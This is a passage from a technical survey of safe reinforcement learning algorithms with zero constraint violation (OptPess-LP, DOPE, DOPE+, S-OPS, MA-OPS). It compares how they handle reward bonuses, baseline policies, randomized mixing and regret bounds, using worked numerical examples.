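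In the running example with 400 plays of B, the largest $\gamma$ is 0.625, and the mixture plays B with probability 0.42. It earns 0.65, which is 0.15 less than the best safe policy. With $H/d=5$ and a width of 0.18, the bonus on B is 0.9, which raises the mixture's estimated reward by 0.375. This is 2.5 times the 0.15 the agent needs, because the formula covers the case where the best policy earns $H$ and the baseline earns nothing. In this example they earn 0.8 and 0.4.

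Liu and colleagues use the following optimistic reward estimate in OptPess-LP:

$$\bar r_h(s,a)=\hat r_h(s,a)+\alpha_r\,\beta_h^k(s,a),\qquad \alpha_r=1+HS+\frac{4H(1+HS)}{d}.$$

The part $1+HS$ covers errors in the average reward and in the transition probabilities, just as it does for cost. The rest compensates for mixing in the baseline. The pessimistic cost of a single choice can exceed its true cost by up to $2(1+HS)\beta$, and multiplying this by $H/d$ gives $2H(1+HS)\beta/d$. Liu and colleagues need twice as much because their proof drops the baseline's share of the mixture, including the bonus on it.

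This makes the bonus very large. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1, $\alpha_r$ is 4,141. After 10,000 visits to a choice, its bonus is still about 200, while the reward for a single step is at most 1. The bonus falls below 1 only after about 600 million visits. Until then, the agent picks policies almost entirely by how uncertain it is about them.

### One episode of OptPess-LP

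Each episode $k$ of OptPess-LP goes as follows.

1. Update the visit counts, the averages $\hat r$, $\hat c$ and $\hat P$, and the widths $\beta$ with the data from the previous episode.
2. Compute the pessimistic costs $\tilde c=\hat c+(1+HS)\beta$ and the optimistic rewards $\bar r=\hat r+\alpha_r\beta$.
3. Estimate the baseline's expected cost with $\tilde c$ and $\hat P$. If it is $\tau-d/2$ or more, run the baseline in this episode and skip to step 6.
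4. Otherwise, solve the linear program below for an occupancy measure $q$.
5. Turn $q$ into a policy by setting $\pi_h(a\mid s)=q_h(s,a)/\sum_b q_h(s,b)$.
6. Run the policy for $H$ steps and record the states, actions, rewards and costs.

The threshold in step 3 is halfway between the baseline's cost and the limit. When the baseline's estimate is below it, at least half of the slack is free for policies that the agent has tried less. The linear program, with $\mu$ for the distribution of starting states, is

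$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{q\ge 0}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\bar r_h(s,a)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{h,s,a} q_h(s,a)\,\tilde c_h(s,a)\le\tau,\\
& \sum_a q_1(s,a)=\mu(s)\quad\text{for every } s,\\
& \sum_a q_{h+1}(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}\hat P_h(s'\mid s,a)\,q_h(s,a)\quad\text{for every } s' \text{ and } h<H.
\end{aligned}$$

The inequality is the safety test. The equations ensure that $q$ describes a policy that could run in the estimated environment. The first fixes where episodes start, and the last requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there. With 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, the program has 500 unknowns, and standard software can solve it easily.

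Step 5 leaves the action undefined in any state that has probability zero under $q$. The agent can take any action there without affecting the safety proof.

The program searches over policies that look only at the current state and step. The mixture in the argument for the bonus isn't such a policy, because it tosses a coin before the episode and follows the chosen policy to the end. Liu and colleagues show that some policy without memory has the same occupancy measure as the mixture. Suppose the coin is fair and, at a given step, policy A is in a certain state in 90% of its episodes and policy B in 10%. When the mixture is in that state at that step, it is following A with probability 0.9. A policy that copies A's choice there with probability 0.9 and B's otherwise, and calculates the weights the same way for every other state and step, takes each action in each state as often as the mixture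 does. Its expected reward and cost are therefore the same.

### DOPE and its choice of model

DOPE keeps the enlarged bonus and also lets the agent choose the transition model it plans with. Yu and colleagues used the same procedure in DOPE+ and changed only the estimates.

1. In the first $K_0$ episodes, run the baseline and record the data.
2. In every later episode, update the averages and the confidence set.
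3. Compute the pessimistic costs $\hat c+R+U$, where $R$ is the cost width and $U$ the penalty for transition errors, and the optimistic rewards.
4. Solve an extended linear program, which picks a policy and a model from the confidence set together.
5. Read off the policy, discard the model, and run the policy.

A policy and a model multiply each other in the formula for expected cost, so a program with both as unknowns would not be linear. The extended program avoids this by using one unknown $q_h(s,a,s')$ for the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ and then moving to $s'$. The reward, the cost and the flow from step to step are linear in these unknowns. The restriction to the confidence set is linear too:

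$$(\hat P_h-\epsilon_h)(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{x}q_h(s,a,x)\ \le\ q_h(s,a,s')\ \le\ (\hat P_h+\epsilon_h)(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{x}q_h(s,a,x).$$

The price is a program with $S$ times as many unknowns, or 5,000 instead of 500 in the problem with 10 states.

Being able to choose a model gives the agent a second source of optimism besides the bonus. Suppose an action leads to a very rewarding state one time in ten. An agent that tries it 20 times has a 12% chance of never reaching that state. If that happens, the action never leads there in the empirical model, and OptPess-LP needs a large enough bonus on the action to make up for the missing reward. With DOPE, the agent can plan as if the action did lead there, because 20 tries are too few to rule out any probability of reaching it. The agent will keep taking the action, where safety allows, until it has enough data to tell how often the action leads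 there.

The proof also benefits because the true model is among the candidates. Yu and colleagues can therefore mix the best safe policy with the baseline in the true environment, and they don't need an extra bonus for errors in the reward estimate caused by a wrong model.

DOPE+ uses the optimistic reward estimate

$$\bar r_h(s,a)=\min\Big\{B,\ \hat r_h(s,a)+\frac{3H}{d}R(s,a,h)+\frac{H}{d}U(s,a,h)\Big\},\qquad B=1+\sqrt{L},$$

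where $L=\ln(HSAK/\delta)$ as before. The mixing argument explains the coefficients. The pessimistic cost exceeds the true cost by at most $2R+U$, so a bonus of $H/d$ times that amount pays for mixing. The remaining $(H/d)R$ is at least $R$, since the slack can't exceed $H$, and it covers the error in the average reward.

The cap $B$ is about 5 in the problem with 10 states. It prevents estimates in the hundreds, like those of OptPess-LP, but it also gives every choice that reaches it the same estimate, so the agent cannot rank those choices until it has enough data on them.

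### Where the regret comes from

The reward that the agent loses falls into parts with different causes. Let $\bar V_k$ be the optimistic estimate of the expected reward of $\pi_k$, the policy the agent runs in episode $k$. For OptPess-LP, Liu and colleagues write the regret as

$$\underbrace{\sum_{\text{opening}}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi_0}\big)}_{\text{opening loss}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{\text{later}}\big(V_r^{\pi^*}-\bar V_k\big)}_{\text{shortfall}}\;+\;\underbrace{\sum_{\text{later}}\big(\bar V_k-V_r^{\pi_k}\big)}_{\text{overestimate}} .$$

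The opening loss comes from the episodes in which the agent runs the baseline $\pi_0$ because no other policy is certified. The number of these episodes grows at most logarithmically with $K$. The bonus makes the estimated reward of the chosen policy at least as large as the best safe reward, so the shortfall between them is zero or negative.

That leaves the overestimate, the difference between the reward the agent predicts for a policy and the reward the policy earns. It shrinks because the agent runs the policy it overestimates, and each run adds data on the choices that caused the error. The agent never has to learn the whole environment, because its estimates for choices it has stopped making can stay poor without reducing its reward.

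The rate follows from a short sum. At the $n$-th visit to a choice, the bonus is $\alpha_r\sqrt{Z/n}$, where $Z$ is the logarithmic factor in the width, and the sum of $1/\sqrt n$ over $N$ visits is at most $2\sqrt N$. At each step the agent makes $K$ visits in total, spread over $SA$ state-action pairs. The sum is largest when it spreads them evenly, which gives $2\sqrt{SAK}$ per step and $2H\sqrt{SAK}$ per episode length. Multiplying by $\alpha_r$, which is roughly $4H^2S/d$, gives a total of order

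$$\frac{H^3}{d}\sqrt{S^3AK},$$

up to logarithms. This is the leading term of Liu and colleagues' bound. The factor $1/d$ enters through the bonus, so the same bonus that removes the shortfall also enlarges the overestimate.

The running example shows the effect of the square root. Suppose the agent starts with no data on B, plays B as often as the test allows, and its averages are accurate. Its average loss per episode is about 0.10 over 10,000 episodes and 0.014 over a million, compared with 0.4 for an agent that always plays A.

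Yu and colleagues split the overestimate for DOPE+ into two errors, one from planning with a chosen model instead of the true one and one from using inflated rewards instead of the true ones. The model error is of order $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$, without a factor of $1/d$, because the cap keeps the inflated rewards from multiplying it. The reward error is larger by a factor of $H/d$. The shortfall can be positive in their analysis, since a capped estimate can't always make up for the reward lost by mixing, but their bound on it has the same order as the reward error.

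### How the bounds compare

The table gives the leading term of each regret bound, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. The last column divides this term by the lower bound for unconstrained problems, which is the regret that no algorithm can avoid on the hardest of them. The lower bound also applies to constrained problems, because the constraint may be one that every policy satisfies.

| Algorithm | Leading term of the regret | If $d$ is proportional to $H$ | Ratio to the lower bound |
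|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | $H^3S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $H^2S^{1.5}\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^{1.5}S/d$ |
| DOPE | $H^3S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $H^2S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H^{1.5}\sqrt S/d$ |
| DOPE+ | $H^{2.5}S\sqrt{AK}/d$ | $H^{1.5}S\sqrt{AK}$ | $H\sqrt S/d$ |
| Lower bound, no constraint | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$ | $H^{1.5}\sqrt{SAK}$ | 1 |

DOPE's regret bound is smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $\sqrt S$, and the tighter penalty in DOPE+ removes a further factor of $\sqrt H$. When the slack $d$ is a fixed share of the episode length $H$, the DOPE+ bound grows with $H$ at the same rate as the lower bound and is larger only by a factor of $\sqrt S$. When the slack is small, the gap also includes a factor of $H/d$. The lower bound in the table doesn't account for the constraint, so it doesn't show whether some algorithm could avoid this extra factor.

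Part of the factor seems to come from requiring zero violation. Liu and colleagues compare OptPess-LP with OptCMDP, an earlier algorithm that plans with a similar linear program but allows violations. OptCMDP's regret bound is $H^2\sqrt{S^3AK}$, smaller than OptPess-LP's by a factor of $H/d$, but its total violation can be of the same order as that bound.

OptPess-PrimalDual is a version of OptPess-LP for an agent that knows only that some policy has a particular cost below the limit, not which policy. It replaces the linear program with a penalty weight on cost, which rises after episodes whose estimated cost is too high, and a safety margin that shrinks over time. The agent can then find its policy by ordinary step-by-step planning, which takes much less computing. Its signed total violation stays below a constant however long it learns, but it may break the limit in early episodes. Its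 regret bound has the same leading term as that of OptPess-LP, so allowing these violations doesn't improve the proven regret.

The table leaves out terms that don't grow with $K$, and in small problems these matter more than the leading terms. For both OptPess-LP and DOPE+, one such term is of order $H^5S^3A/d^2$ when the slack is at most 1. With 10 states, 5 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 1, this is 500 million, even with every constant and logarithm set to 1. No agent can lose more than 10 per episode, so the DOPE+ bound gives no information before about 55 million episodes, and the OptPess-LP bound gives none before about 130 million. DOPE+'s leading term, shown in the table, exceeds its constant term only after 5 billion episodes.

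### Several rewards at once

Combining optimistic rewards with pessimistic costs also works for agents with more than one goal. Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, study an agent that collects several kinds of reward, such as speed and energy saving, under one or more cost limits. They assume the agent knows a strictly safe policy and its expected costs, and prove zero violation for every policy it runs.

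The target is a safe policy that no other safe policy beats on one reward without doing worse on another. Many policies usually meet this condition, and a stated preference between the rewards selects one. Solving the problem without the limits and then discarding the unsafe solutions can miss these policies. In the running example, the only optimal policy without the limit is to play B every time. That policy is unsafe, and discarding it leaves no candidates, even though a best safe policy exists.

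In each episode, the algorithm moves the occupancy measure one step towards higher estimated reward, within the pessimistic cost limits, instead of fully solving a new linear program. At the end it averages the occupancy measures of all the policies it ran and returns the policy that corresponds to the average. This policy is safe because each policy in the average is safe and expected cost is linear in the occupancy measure. Its distance from the best policy for the given preference shrinks as $1/\sqrt K$.

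In a second version, the agent explores before anyone states a preference, guided by its uncertainty about rewards and transitions. Afterwards it can compute a safe policy for any preference without running another episode. Li and colleagues also weaken the assumption about the baseline. If the agent knows a strictly safe policy but not its costs, it can estimate them cautiously and still never exceed the limit. If it knows neither, Li and colleagues can guarantee only that the total violation stays below a constant.

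### Simulations on very small problems

The DOPE paper tested the algorithm on two simulated problems, averaging results over 20 runs. One has three states, and in the other a wireless base station tries to keep a media-streaming viewer's buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast service. The baseline was the best policy for a limit set at 20% of the real one, so its slack was at least 80% of the real limit. The paper compared DOPE with OptPess-LP, OptCMDP and AlwaysSafe. Yu and colleagues describe AlwaysSafe as relying on a simplified model of the transitions and having no regret bound. DOPE performed significantly better than earlier methods that combine optimism with pessimism.

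This was a favourable test because a slack of 80% is large, and both the bonus and the opening phase grow as the slack shrinks. Solving for such a baseline requires knowledge of the true environment, which a real agent wouldn't have. The DOPE paper also tests different baselines, which is more relevant to someone whose existing policy is closer to the limit.

Yu and colleagues used a baseline with less slack when they compared DOPE+ with DOPE. They modified the three-state problem and gave the agent two actions. The first has no reward and no cost, and it moves the agent to the next state with probability 0.2. The second has a reward of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 depending on the state and a cost of 1 in every state, and it moves the agent on with probability 0.8. Episodes last 30 steps and the cost limit is 18, so the agent can take the second action up to 18 times per episode on average. For the baseline,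 they drew random policies with an expected cost below 15, so the guaranteed slack is 3, a sixth of the limit, and $H/d$ is 10.

DOPE+ performed best, but the problem has only 180 choices to learn about, so the agent visited each one more than 33,000 times on average over the 200,000 episodes. Even with that much data, the regret bound is uninformative. Its constant term is about 146 million with all constant factors and logarithms set to 1, while no agent could lose more than 6 million in the whole experiment. The simulation is evidence that a smaller penalty helps in practice, on a problem small enough to tabulate in full.

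In this comparison, Yu and colleagues ran the baseline until each algorithm's linear program had a solution and counted regret only from then on. Their results therefore omit the reward lost in this opening phase and any difference between the two algorithms in how long it lasts.

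## Two ways to begin: the baseline alone, or mixed with an untested policy

Before the first episode the agent has no data, so it must allow for large errors in its cost estimates. In the problem with 10 states, 5 actions and 10 steps, OptPess-LP adds a penalty of about 490 to every untried choice, although no episode can cost more than 10. So no policy passes the safety test, not even the known safe baseline.

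The agent knows the baseline's total expected cost, but the test doesn't use it. The linear program combines choices from many policies, so it needs a cost for each choice, which can't be worked out from the total. OptPess-LP, DOPE and DOPE+ therefore run only the baseline until it passes the test using data from those runs. S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search), an algorithm by Stradi and colleagues, uses the known total directly and can try other policies from the first episode.

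In what follows, $c$ is the baseline's known expected cost, so the slack is $d=\tau-c$.

### Running the baseline until it passes

OptPess-LP tests the baseline again in every episode. *DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy et al., 2021) instead fixes the number of baseline episodes in advance, and DOPE+ does the same with a smaller number.

A short argument gives the number for DOPE. Call the amount by which the estimate may exceed the baseline's true cost the excess. The baseline passes once the excess is at most $d$. Suppose it fails in each of the first $n$ episodes. The excesses of those episodes then add up to more than $nd$. But every one of these episodes adds data on the choices the baseline makes, so the excess shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, and the sum grows only as $\sqrt n$. For DOPE the sum is at most of order $H^2S\sqrt{An}$, and therefore

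$$nd\ <\ H^2S\sqrt{An}\qquad\text{or}\qquad n\ <\ \frac{H^4S^2A}{d^2},$$

up to constants and logarithms. The square of the slack appears because an agent with half the slack needs estimates twice as precise, which takes four times the data.

The same argument applies to the other two algorithms, with their own penalties. The penalty in OptPess-LP is larger by a factor of $\sqrt S$, which multiplies the count by $S$. The penalty in DOPE+ is smaller by a factor of $\sqrt H$, which divides the count by $H$. The last column of the table gives the bounds for a problem with 21 states, 2 actions, 10 steps and a slack of 4.

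| Algorithm | When the agent leaves the baseline | Bound on baseline-only episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptPess-LP | when the baseline's pessimistic cost is below $\tau-d/2$ | $H^4S^3A/\min(d,d^2)$ | 46 million |
| DOPE | after a number of episodes fixed in advance | $H^4S^2A/d^2$ | 551,000 |
| DOPE+ | after a number of episodes fixed in advance | $H^3S^2A/d^2$ | 55,000 |

When the slack is above 1, Liu and colleagues divide by $d$ rather than $d^2$. Dividing by $d^2$ would make the first count about 12 million.

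Fixing the number of baseline runs in advance is awkward, because the theory gives only its order and someone has to choose the constant. If the number is too small, the agent stops running the baseline while the linear program still has no solution, and DOPE has no rule for that case. In their simulations, Yu and colleagues instead ran the baseline until the program had a solution. The safety proof still holds under this rule, since every policy that solves the program has passed the test.

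### The media-streaming problem

The example in the table is the media-streaming problem on which Bura and colleagues tested DOPE. The viewer's buffer holds up to 20 packets, so there are 21 states. At each of 10 steps the base station chooses the fast service, which delivers a packet with probability 0.9, or the slow one, which delivers a packet with probability 0.1. It may use the fast service 5 times per episode on average. The baseline is the best policy for a limit of 1 use, so its slack is 4. (An appendix to the paper puts the baseline's limit at 0.5 uses. The slack would then be 4.5, and DOPE's count would fall to about 436,000.)

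Five hundred thousand episodes is a long time to run a policy that uses a fifth of the permitted fast service, in a problem with only 420 choices to learn about. But the counts leave out constants, whose effect differs between the algorithms.

The figure of 46 million episodes is about right for OptPess-LP. In a run of 100 million episodes with $\delta=0.05$, the penalty on a choice after $N$ visits is $211\sqrt{33.3/N}$. The baseline's true cost is 1 and the threshold is 3, so if the agent's averages are accurate, the ten penalties along the baseline's path must add up to less than 2. That takes at least 37 million episodes, and more if the baseline spreads its visits over several states. Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP without scaling down its confidence widths and found that it chose the baseline for long stretches. Its regret grew linearly with the number of episodes, while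 DOPE's had begun to level off.

The figure for DOPE+ is too low. One part of its penalty, $4S\sqrt{HA/K}$, stays constant throughout the run and adds about $3{,}757/\sqrt K$ over the ten steps to the estimated cost of every policy. Unless the run lasts at least 564,000 episodes, this addition alone exceeds the limit of 5, and by the theorem's formula the agent never leaves the baseline. A bound with a leading term ten times smaller than another's therefore does not necessarily make the opening phase ten times shorter.

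In a third problem that Bura and colleagues tested, a shop orders stock each day for a week and tries to earn as much as possible while keeping its purchasing and storage costs under a limit. They report that DOPE's regret grows in a straight line at first and bends when the baseline episodes end.

### What the agent knows when it leaves the baseline

In the opening phase, the agent learns only about the choices the baseline makes, so the penalties on all other choices stay as large as they were at the start.

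The agent can still leave the baseline by making an untried choice very rarely. Liu and colleagues point out that once the baseline's estimate is strictly below the limit, infinitely many policies close to the baseline also pass. In the media-streaming problem, the threshold leaves 2 units of the slack free for such departures and the penalty on an untried choice is about 1,200, so the agent can make one untried choice in about one episode in 600. After 100 tries, the penalty on that choice falls to a tenth, and the agent can make it in about one episode in 60.

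Bura and colleagues argue that when DOPE's opening phase ends, at least one policy besides the baseline passes, and that this policy has a positive probability of making each choice the best safe policy makes. The probability may be tiny, but it lets the agent try those choices and start learning about them.

### S-OPS: a draw before each episode

Stradi and colleagues designed S-OPS for rewards that an adversary may change from one episode to the next. Averages of past rewards may not predict the next reward, so the agent can't plan with a reward estimate the way OptPess-LP and DOPE do. Instead, it keeps a candidate policy and adjusts it slightly after each episode. Episode $k$ goes as follows.

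1. Make the candidate's more rewarding choices more likely, judging by the previous episode. Then move to the nearest occupancy measure that meets the limit under optimistic costs, which are estimates lowered by the uncertainty.
2. Compute the candidate's pessimistic cost $w$. For each choice, take the highest probability with which the candidate could make it under any model in the confidence set, multiply by the pessimistic cost of the choice, and add up the results. If the sum exceeds $H$, set $w=H$.
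3. If $w\le\tau$, run the candidate. Otherwise draw the baseline with probability $\lambda$ and the candidate with probability $1-\lambda$.
4. Follow the drawn policy for all $H$ steps and record the data.

Step 1 deliberately uses lowered costs so that, on the good event, it admits every safe policy, including the best one. It also admits unsafe policies, and the draw in step 3 has to compensate for them.

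The formula for $\lambda$ follows from the linearity of expected cost. The baseline costs $c$ and, on the good event, the candidate costs at most $w$, so the expected cost of the draw is at most $\lambda c+(1-\lambda)w$. Setting this equal to the limit and solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\lambda=\frac{w-\tau}{w-c},\qquad 1-\lambda=\frac{\tau-c}{w-c}=\frac{d}{w-c}.$$

With several constraints, the agent computes $\lambda$ for each one that the candidate might break and uses the largest. Stradi and colleagues assume that the agent knows the baseline's cost exactly. Zuo and Stradi need only an upper bound on it, which replaces $c$ in the formula and makes the agent play the baseline slightly more often.

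Since $w$ is at most $H$, the agent runs the candidate with probability at least $d/(H-c)$ in every episode, including the first. In the media-streaming problem this lower bound is 4/9. Over the 551,000 episodes in which DOPE would learn only about the baseline's choices, S-OPS would run a candidate about 245,000 times. The start is slower with less slack. If the baseline used the fast service 4.9 times on average, the agent could run a candidate in only one episode in 51.

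In the running example, the baseline plays A at a cost of 0.3, the limit is 0.5, and the candidate policy always plays B. With no data on B, $w$ is 1, and the agent may play B with probability $0.2/0.7=2/7$. Once it can bound B's cost by 0.7, the probability rises to $0.2/0.4=1/2$. With the widths of S-OPS, reaching that bound takes more than 6,000 plays of B in a run of 100,000 episodes.

At that point the agent's lower bound on B's cost is 0.5. As the lower bound rises further, the optimistic limit excludes "always play B", and the candidate starts to play A some of the time. For example, if the agent knows that B costs between 0.55 and 0.65, the candidate can play B with probability at most 0.8, and its pessimistic cost is 0.58. The agent then runs the candidate in 71% of episodes and plays B in 57% overall. With unlimited data, the candidate becomes the best safe policy, which plays B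 two thirds of the time, and the agent no longer needs the baseline.

S-OPS thus has no opening phase in which it waits for a test to pass, but it loses reward in every episode where it draws the baseline. Its regret, like that of the other algorithms, grows as $\sqrt K$, with a factor that increases as the slack shrinks.

### What the draw does not promise

The expected cost is within the limit when averaged over the possible outcomes of the draw. If the draw selects the candidate, the agent follows it to the end of the episode, and that policy's expected cost may exceed the limit. In the first episode of the media-streaming problem, the agent has a 4/9 chance of running a policy it knows nothing about. That policy might use the fast service in all ten steps, which is twice the limit.

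Suppose the limit on the probability of a crash is 0.01, as in the earlier example, and the baseline crashes in 0.5% of episodes. While the agent knows nothing about its candidate policy, it can run that policy in about one episode in 200, or about 50 times in 10,000 episodes. If the candidate always crashes, these runs add 50 crashes to the 50 or so that the baseline causes. The total of about 100 is what the limit allows, but half of the crashes happen in episodes where a crash was certain once the agent had drawn the candidate.

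Whether such an episode counts as safe depends on whether the limit applies before or after the draw. Under the zero-violation guarantee, it applies before, so a passenger who gets into the car at that point always faces an expected cost within the limit. It would also be hard to justify rejecting the draw while accepting the other algorithms, because the best safe policy may itself be a coin toss, as in the running example.

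The case against mixing is that the policy is drawn before the car moves, so an engineer who saw that the drawn policy fails the pessimistic test would have time to stop it. If the engineer stopped it every time, the agent would run only the baseline and certified policies, as in OptPess-LP. The extra exploration in S-OPS therefore comes entirely from episodes that someone applying the limit after the draw would forbid. This is easy to accept when the limit is on a shared resource, such as a base station's fast service, because a heavy user in one episode is balanced by a light one in another. It's much harder to accept when the limit is on injuries.

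Bura and colleagues warn that even under DOPE, which does not choose between policies at random, a system could spend a small fraction of its time in harmful states. This might be unacceptable in a power grid where such a state trips the breakers. Choosing a policy at random for each episode makes the cost vary more between episodes. Suppose a problem has one state and ten steps, and one action costs 1 while the other costs 0. An agent that tosses a fair coin once and repeats the chosen action throughout has a total cost of either 0 or 10. An agent that tosses the coin at each step has the same expected cost of 5, but its cost reaches 10 with a probability of only 1 in 1,024.

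### Why the agent can't merge the two policies

The last comparison suggests a remedy. The agent could replace the draw with the single memoryless policy that has the same occupancy measure. If $\hat\pi$ is the candidate, the merged policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ with probability

$$\pi_h(a\mid s)=\frac{\lambda\,q_h^{\pi_0}(s,a)+(1-\lambda)\,q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,a)}{\sum_b\big[\lambda\,q_h^{\pi_0}(s,b)+(1-\lambda)\,q_h^{\hat\pi}(s,b)\big]}.$$

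The occupancy measures $q$ depend on the transition probabilities, which the agent doesn't know. This doesn't matter in a one-step problem, because every policy starts from the same distribution of states. With more steps, the agent has to know how often each policy reaches each state, and a wrong estimate can make the merged policy unsafe even though the draw is safe.

Suppose an episode has two steps, and the only possible cost is 1, incurred by taking a risky action in state X at the second step. The baseline reaches X in 90% of its episodes but never takes the risky action there, so its cost is 0. The candidate reaches X in 10% of its episodes and always takes the risky action. Choosing between the two policies with a fair coin at the start of each episode gives an expected cost of 0.05. The correct merged policy takes the risky action in X with probability 0.1, because the baseline accounts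 for nine out of ten arrivals in X.

Now suppose the agent knows that the baseline has zero cost but wrongly believes that it never reaches X. The agent concludes that only the candidate reaches X, so it always takes the risky action there. The merged policy still follows the baseline's first step half of the time, so it reaches X in half of all episodes, and its expected cost is 0.5, ten times that of the draw. The bounds $c$ and $w$ apply to each policy separately, so they do not bound the cost of combining the baseline's route to X with the candidate's behaviour there.

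S-OPS avoids the problem by following the policy it draws for the whole episode instead of merging the policies. Its actions therefore depend on the result of the draw as well as the current state and step, so Stradi and colleagues call the policies it runs non-Markovian. Liu and colleagues can merge policies in their proof because they work in the estimated model, where the transition probabilities are known, and rely on the penalties to cover the difference from the real environment. The same penalties keep OptPess-LP on the baseline for tens of millions of episodes in the media-streaming problem.

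## How the regret depends on the baseline's slack

The baseline's slack determines how often the agent may run a policy that it can't yet certify. In the running example, the baseline costs 0.3, and an agent with no data on B may play it with probability 0.29. If the baseline cost 0.48, the mixing rule would allow a probability of only 0.02/0.52, or about 0.04. At that rate the agent needs 2,600 episodes instead of 350 to try B 100 times. At a cost of 0.5 there is no slack, and the agent never tries B.

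A small slack also costs reward long after the start. Let $e=w-\tau$ be the excess of a candidate policy, the amount by which its pessimistic cost is above the limit. The mixing rule draws the baseline with probability

$$\lambda=\frac{e}{e+d}.$$

Once learning has reduced the excess to 0.01, the agent draws the baseline in 5% of episodes if the slack is 0.2 and in a third of them if the slack is 0.02. When the excess is small compared with the slack, the probability $\lambda$ of drawing the baseline is close to $e/d$. The excess shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of episodes, so its sum over $K$ episodes grows as $\sqrt K$, and the number of baseline draws grows as $\sqrt K/d$. OptPess-LP and DOPE+ don't draw between two policies, but their reward bonus contains $H/d$, and their regret bounds have the same $\sqrt K/d$ factor.

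The loss from each draw depends on how much reward the baseline earns. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) proves regret bounds for one-step problems that are proportional to $(1-r_0)/d$, where $r_0$ is the baseline's expected reward, $d$ is its slack, and 1 is the most that any action can earn. This ratio is 2 for a baseline that earns 0.96 with a slack of 0.02, and also for one that earns nothing with a slack of 0.5. The bounds for longer episodes cover the worst case, a baseline that earns nothing, so they include the slack but not $r_0$.

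### The bounds from 2021 to 2026

The table shows how each bound depends on the number of episodes $K$, the slack $d$ and the Slater margin $\rho$, the largest slack that any policy attains. It omits logarithms and all factors of $H$, $S$ and $A$. The last column sets those factors to 1 and uses $d=0.01$, $\rho=0.5$ and $K=10^6$.

| Algorithm | Rewards | Growth of the regret bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
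| OptPess-LP (2021) | random | $\sqrt K/d+1/\min\{d,d^2\}$ | 110,000 |
| DOPE+ (2024) | random | $\sqrt K/d+1/d^2$ | 110,000 |
| S-OPS, original analysis | arbitrary | $\sqrt K/\min\{d,d^2\}$ | 10,000,000 |
| S-OPS, 2026 analysis | arbitrary | $\sqrt K/d$ | 100,000 |
| MA-OPS (2026) | arbitrary | $\sqrt K/\rho+1/(d\rho)$ | 2,200 |

The last two rows are from Zuo and Stradi (October 2026). They improved the proof for S-OPS without changing the algorithm, then built MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search) on top of it.

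The original bound for S-OPS is far worse than the others when the slack is small. In the example it is 10 million, even though the agent can lose at most 1 per episode, or 1 million in total. When the slack is above 1, which is possible only in episodes with several steps, the original bound also grows as $1/d$, but it is still $H$ times as large as the new one.

### The step that saves a factor

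The regret that S-OPS incurs by drawing the baseline is at most $H$ times the sum of the probabilities $\lambda_k$ over all episodes. Rearranging the mixing rule gives

$$\lambda_k\,d=(1-\lambda_k)\,e_k,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{(1-\lambda_k)\,e_k}{d}.$$

The first equation balances the baseline's slack, weighted by how often the agent draws the baseline, against the excess that the candidate may add, weighted by how often the agent draws the candidate.

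The weight $1-\lambda_k$ is the probability that the agent runs the candidate in episode $k$. When it does, it collects data on the candidate's choices, and these data reduce the excess in later episodes. The weighted sum $\sum_k(1-\lambda_k)e_k$ therefore grows only as $\sqrt K$, and dividing it by $d$ gives $\sqrt K/d$.

The original analysis summed the excesses without the weight, so it also counted the episodes in which the agent drew the baseline. The agent may have learned nothing new about the candidate in those episodes, so the excess could stay large. Stradi and colleagues bounded the sum by using the agent's probability of at least $d/H$ of running the candidate in every episode, which multiplies the bound by $H/d$.

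The unweighted formula can be loose. In the running example, with a baseline cost of 0.48 and no data on B, the excess is 0.5 and the slack is 0.02. The weighted formula gives a probability of drawing the baseline of $0.0385\times 25\approx 0.96$, while the unweighted formula gives 25.

Zuo and Stradi credit the weighting to a lemma in *Replicable Constrained Bandits*, by Bollini, Genalti and colleagues (2026). That paper studies algorithms that with high probability make the same sequence of decisions when someone repeats the experiment.

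### Searching for a baseline with more slack

The remaining factor $1/d$ depends on which safe policy the agent knew at the start, and the Slater margin $\rho$ may be much larger than $d$. MA-OPS first searches for a policy with a slack of at least $\rho/2$, without breaking the limit, and then runs S-OPS with that policy as the baseline.

The agent doesn't know $\rho$, so it needs an estimate that is never too low. If the estimate were too low, the agent could stop with a policy whose slack is much smaller than $\rho/2$. In the notation of DOPE's safety test, and with a single limit, the optimistic estimate is

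$$\bar\rho=\min\Big\{H,\ \max_{\pi,\,P'}\big[\tau-V^{\pi}(\hat c-R,\,P')\big]\Big\},$$

where $P'$ ranges over the confidence set. The agent lowers every cost by its width and picks the policy and the model that together look most cautious. On the good event, the truly most cautious policy and the true model are among the options, and lowered costs can only make them look better, so $\bar\rho\ge\rho$. A linear program solves this problem.

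The policy $\hat\pi$ that attains the maximum is only a candidate, because it may look cautious through lack of data. The agent therefore checks it pessimistically:

$$w=\min\Big\{H,\ \max_{P'}V^{\hat\pi}(\hat c+R,\,P')\Big\},\qquad \underline\rho=\tau-w.$$

This check is tighter than the one in S-OPS because MA-OPS evaluates the whole policy under one model. S-OPS takes the highest probability of each choice separately and may use a different model for each. For example, if a policy reaches each of two hazardous states at the same step with probability between 0.4 and 0.6, S-OPS allows for a total of 1.2, but the total under any single model is at most 1.

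If $2d\ge H$, there is nothing to search for, since $\rho$ can't exceed $H$. Otherwise the search starts with a candidate that picks actions uniformly at random and has $w=H$. After each run of a candidate, the search goes through these steps.

1. Update the estimates with the data from that run, and compute $\bar\rho$ and a new candidate $\hat\pi$.
2. If $d\ge\bar\rho/2$, stop and keep the given baseline.
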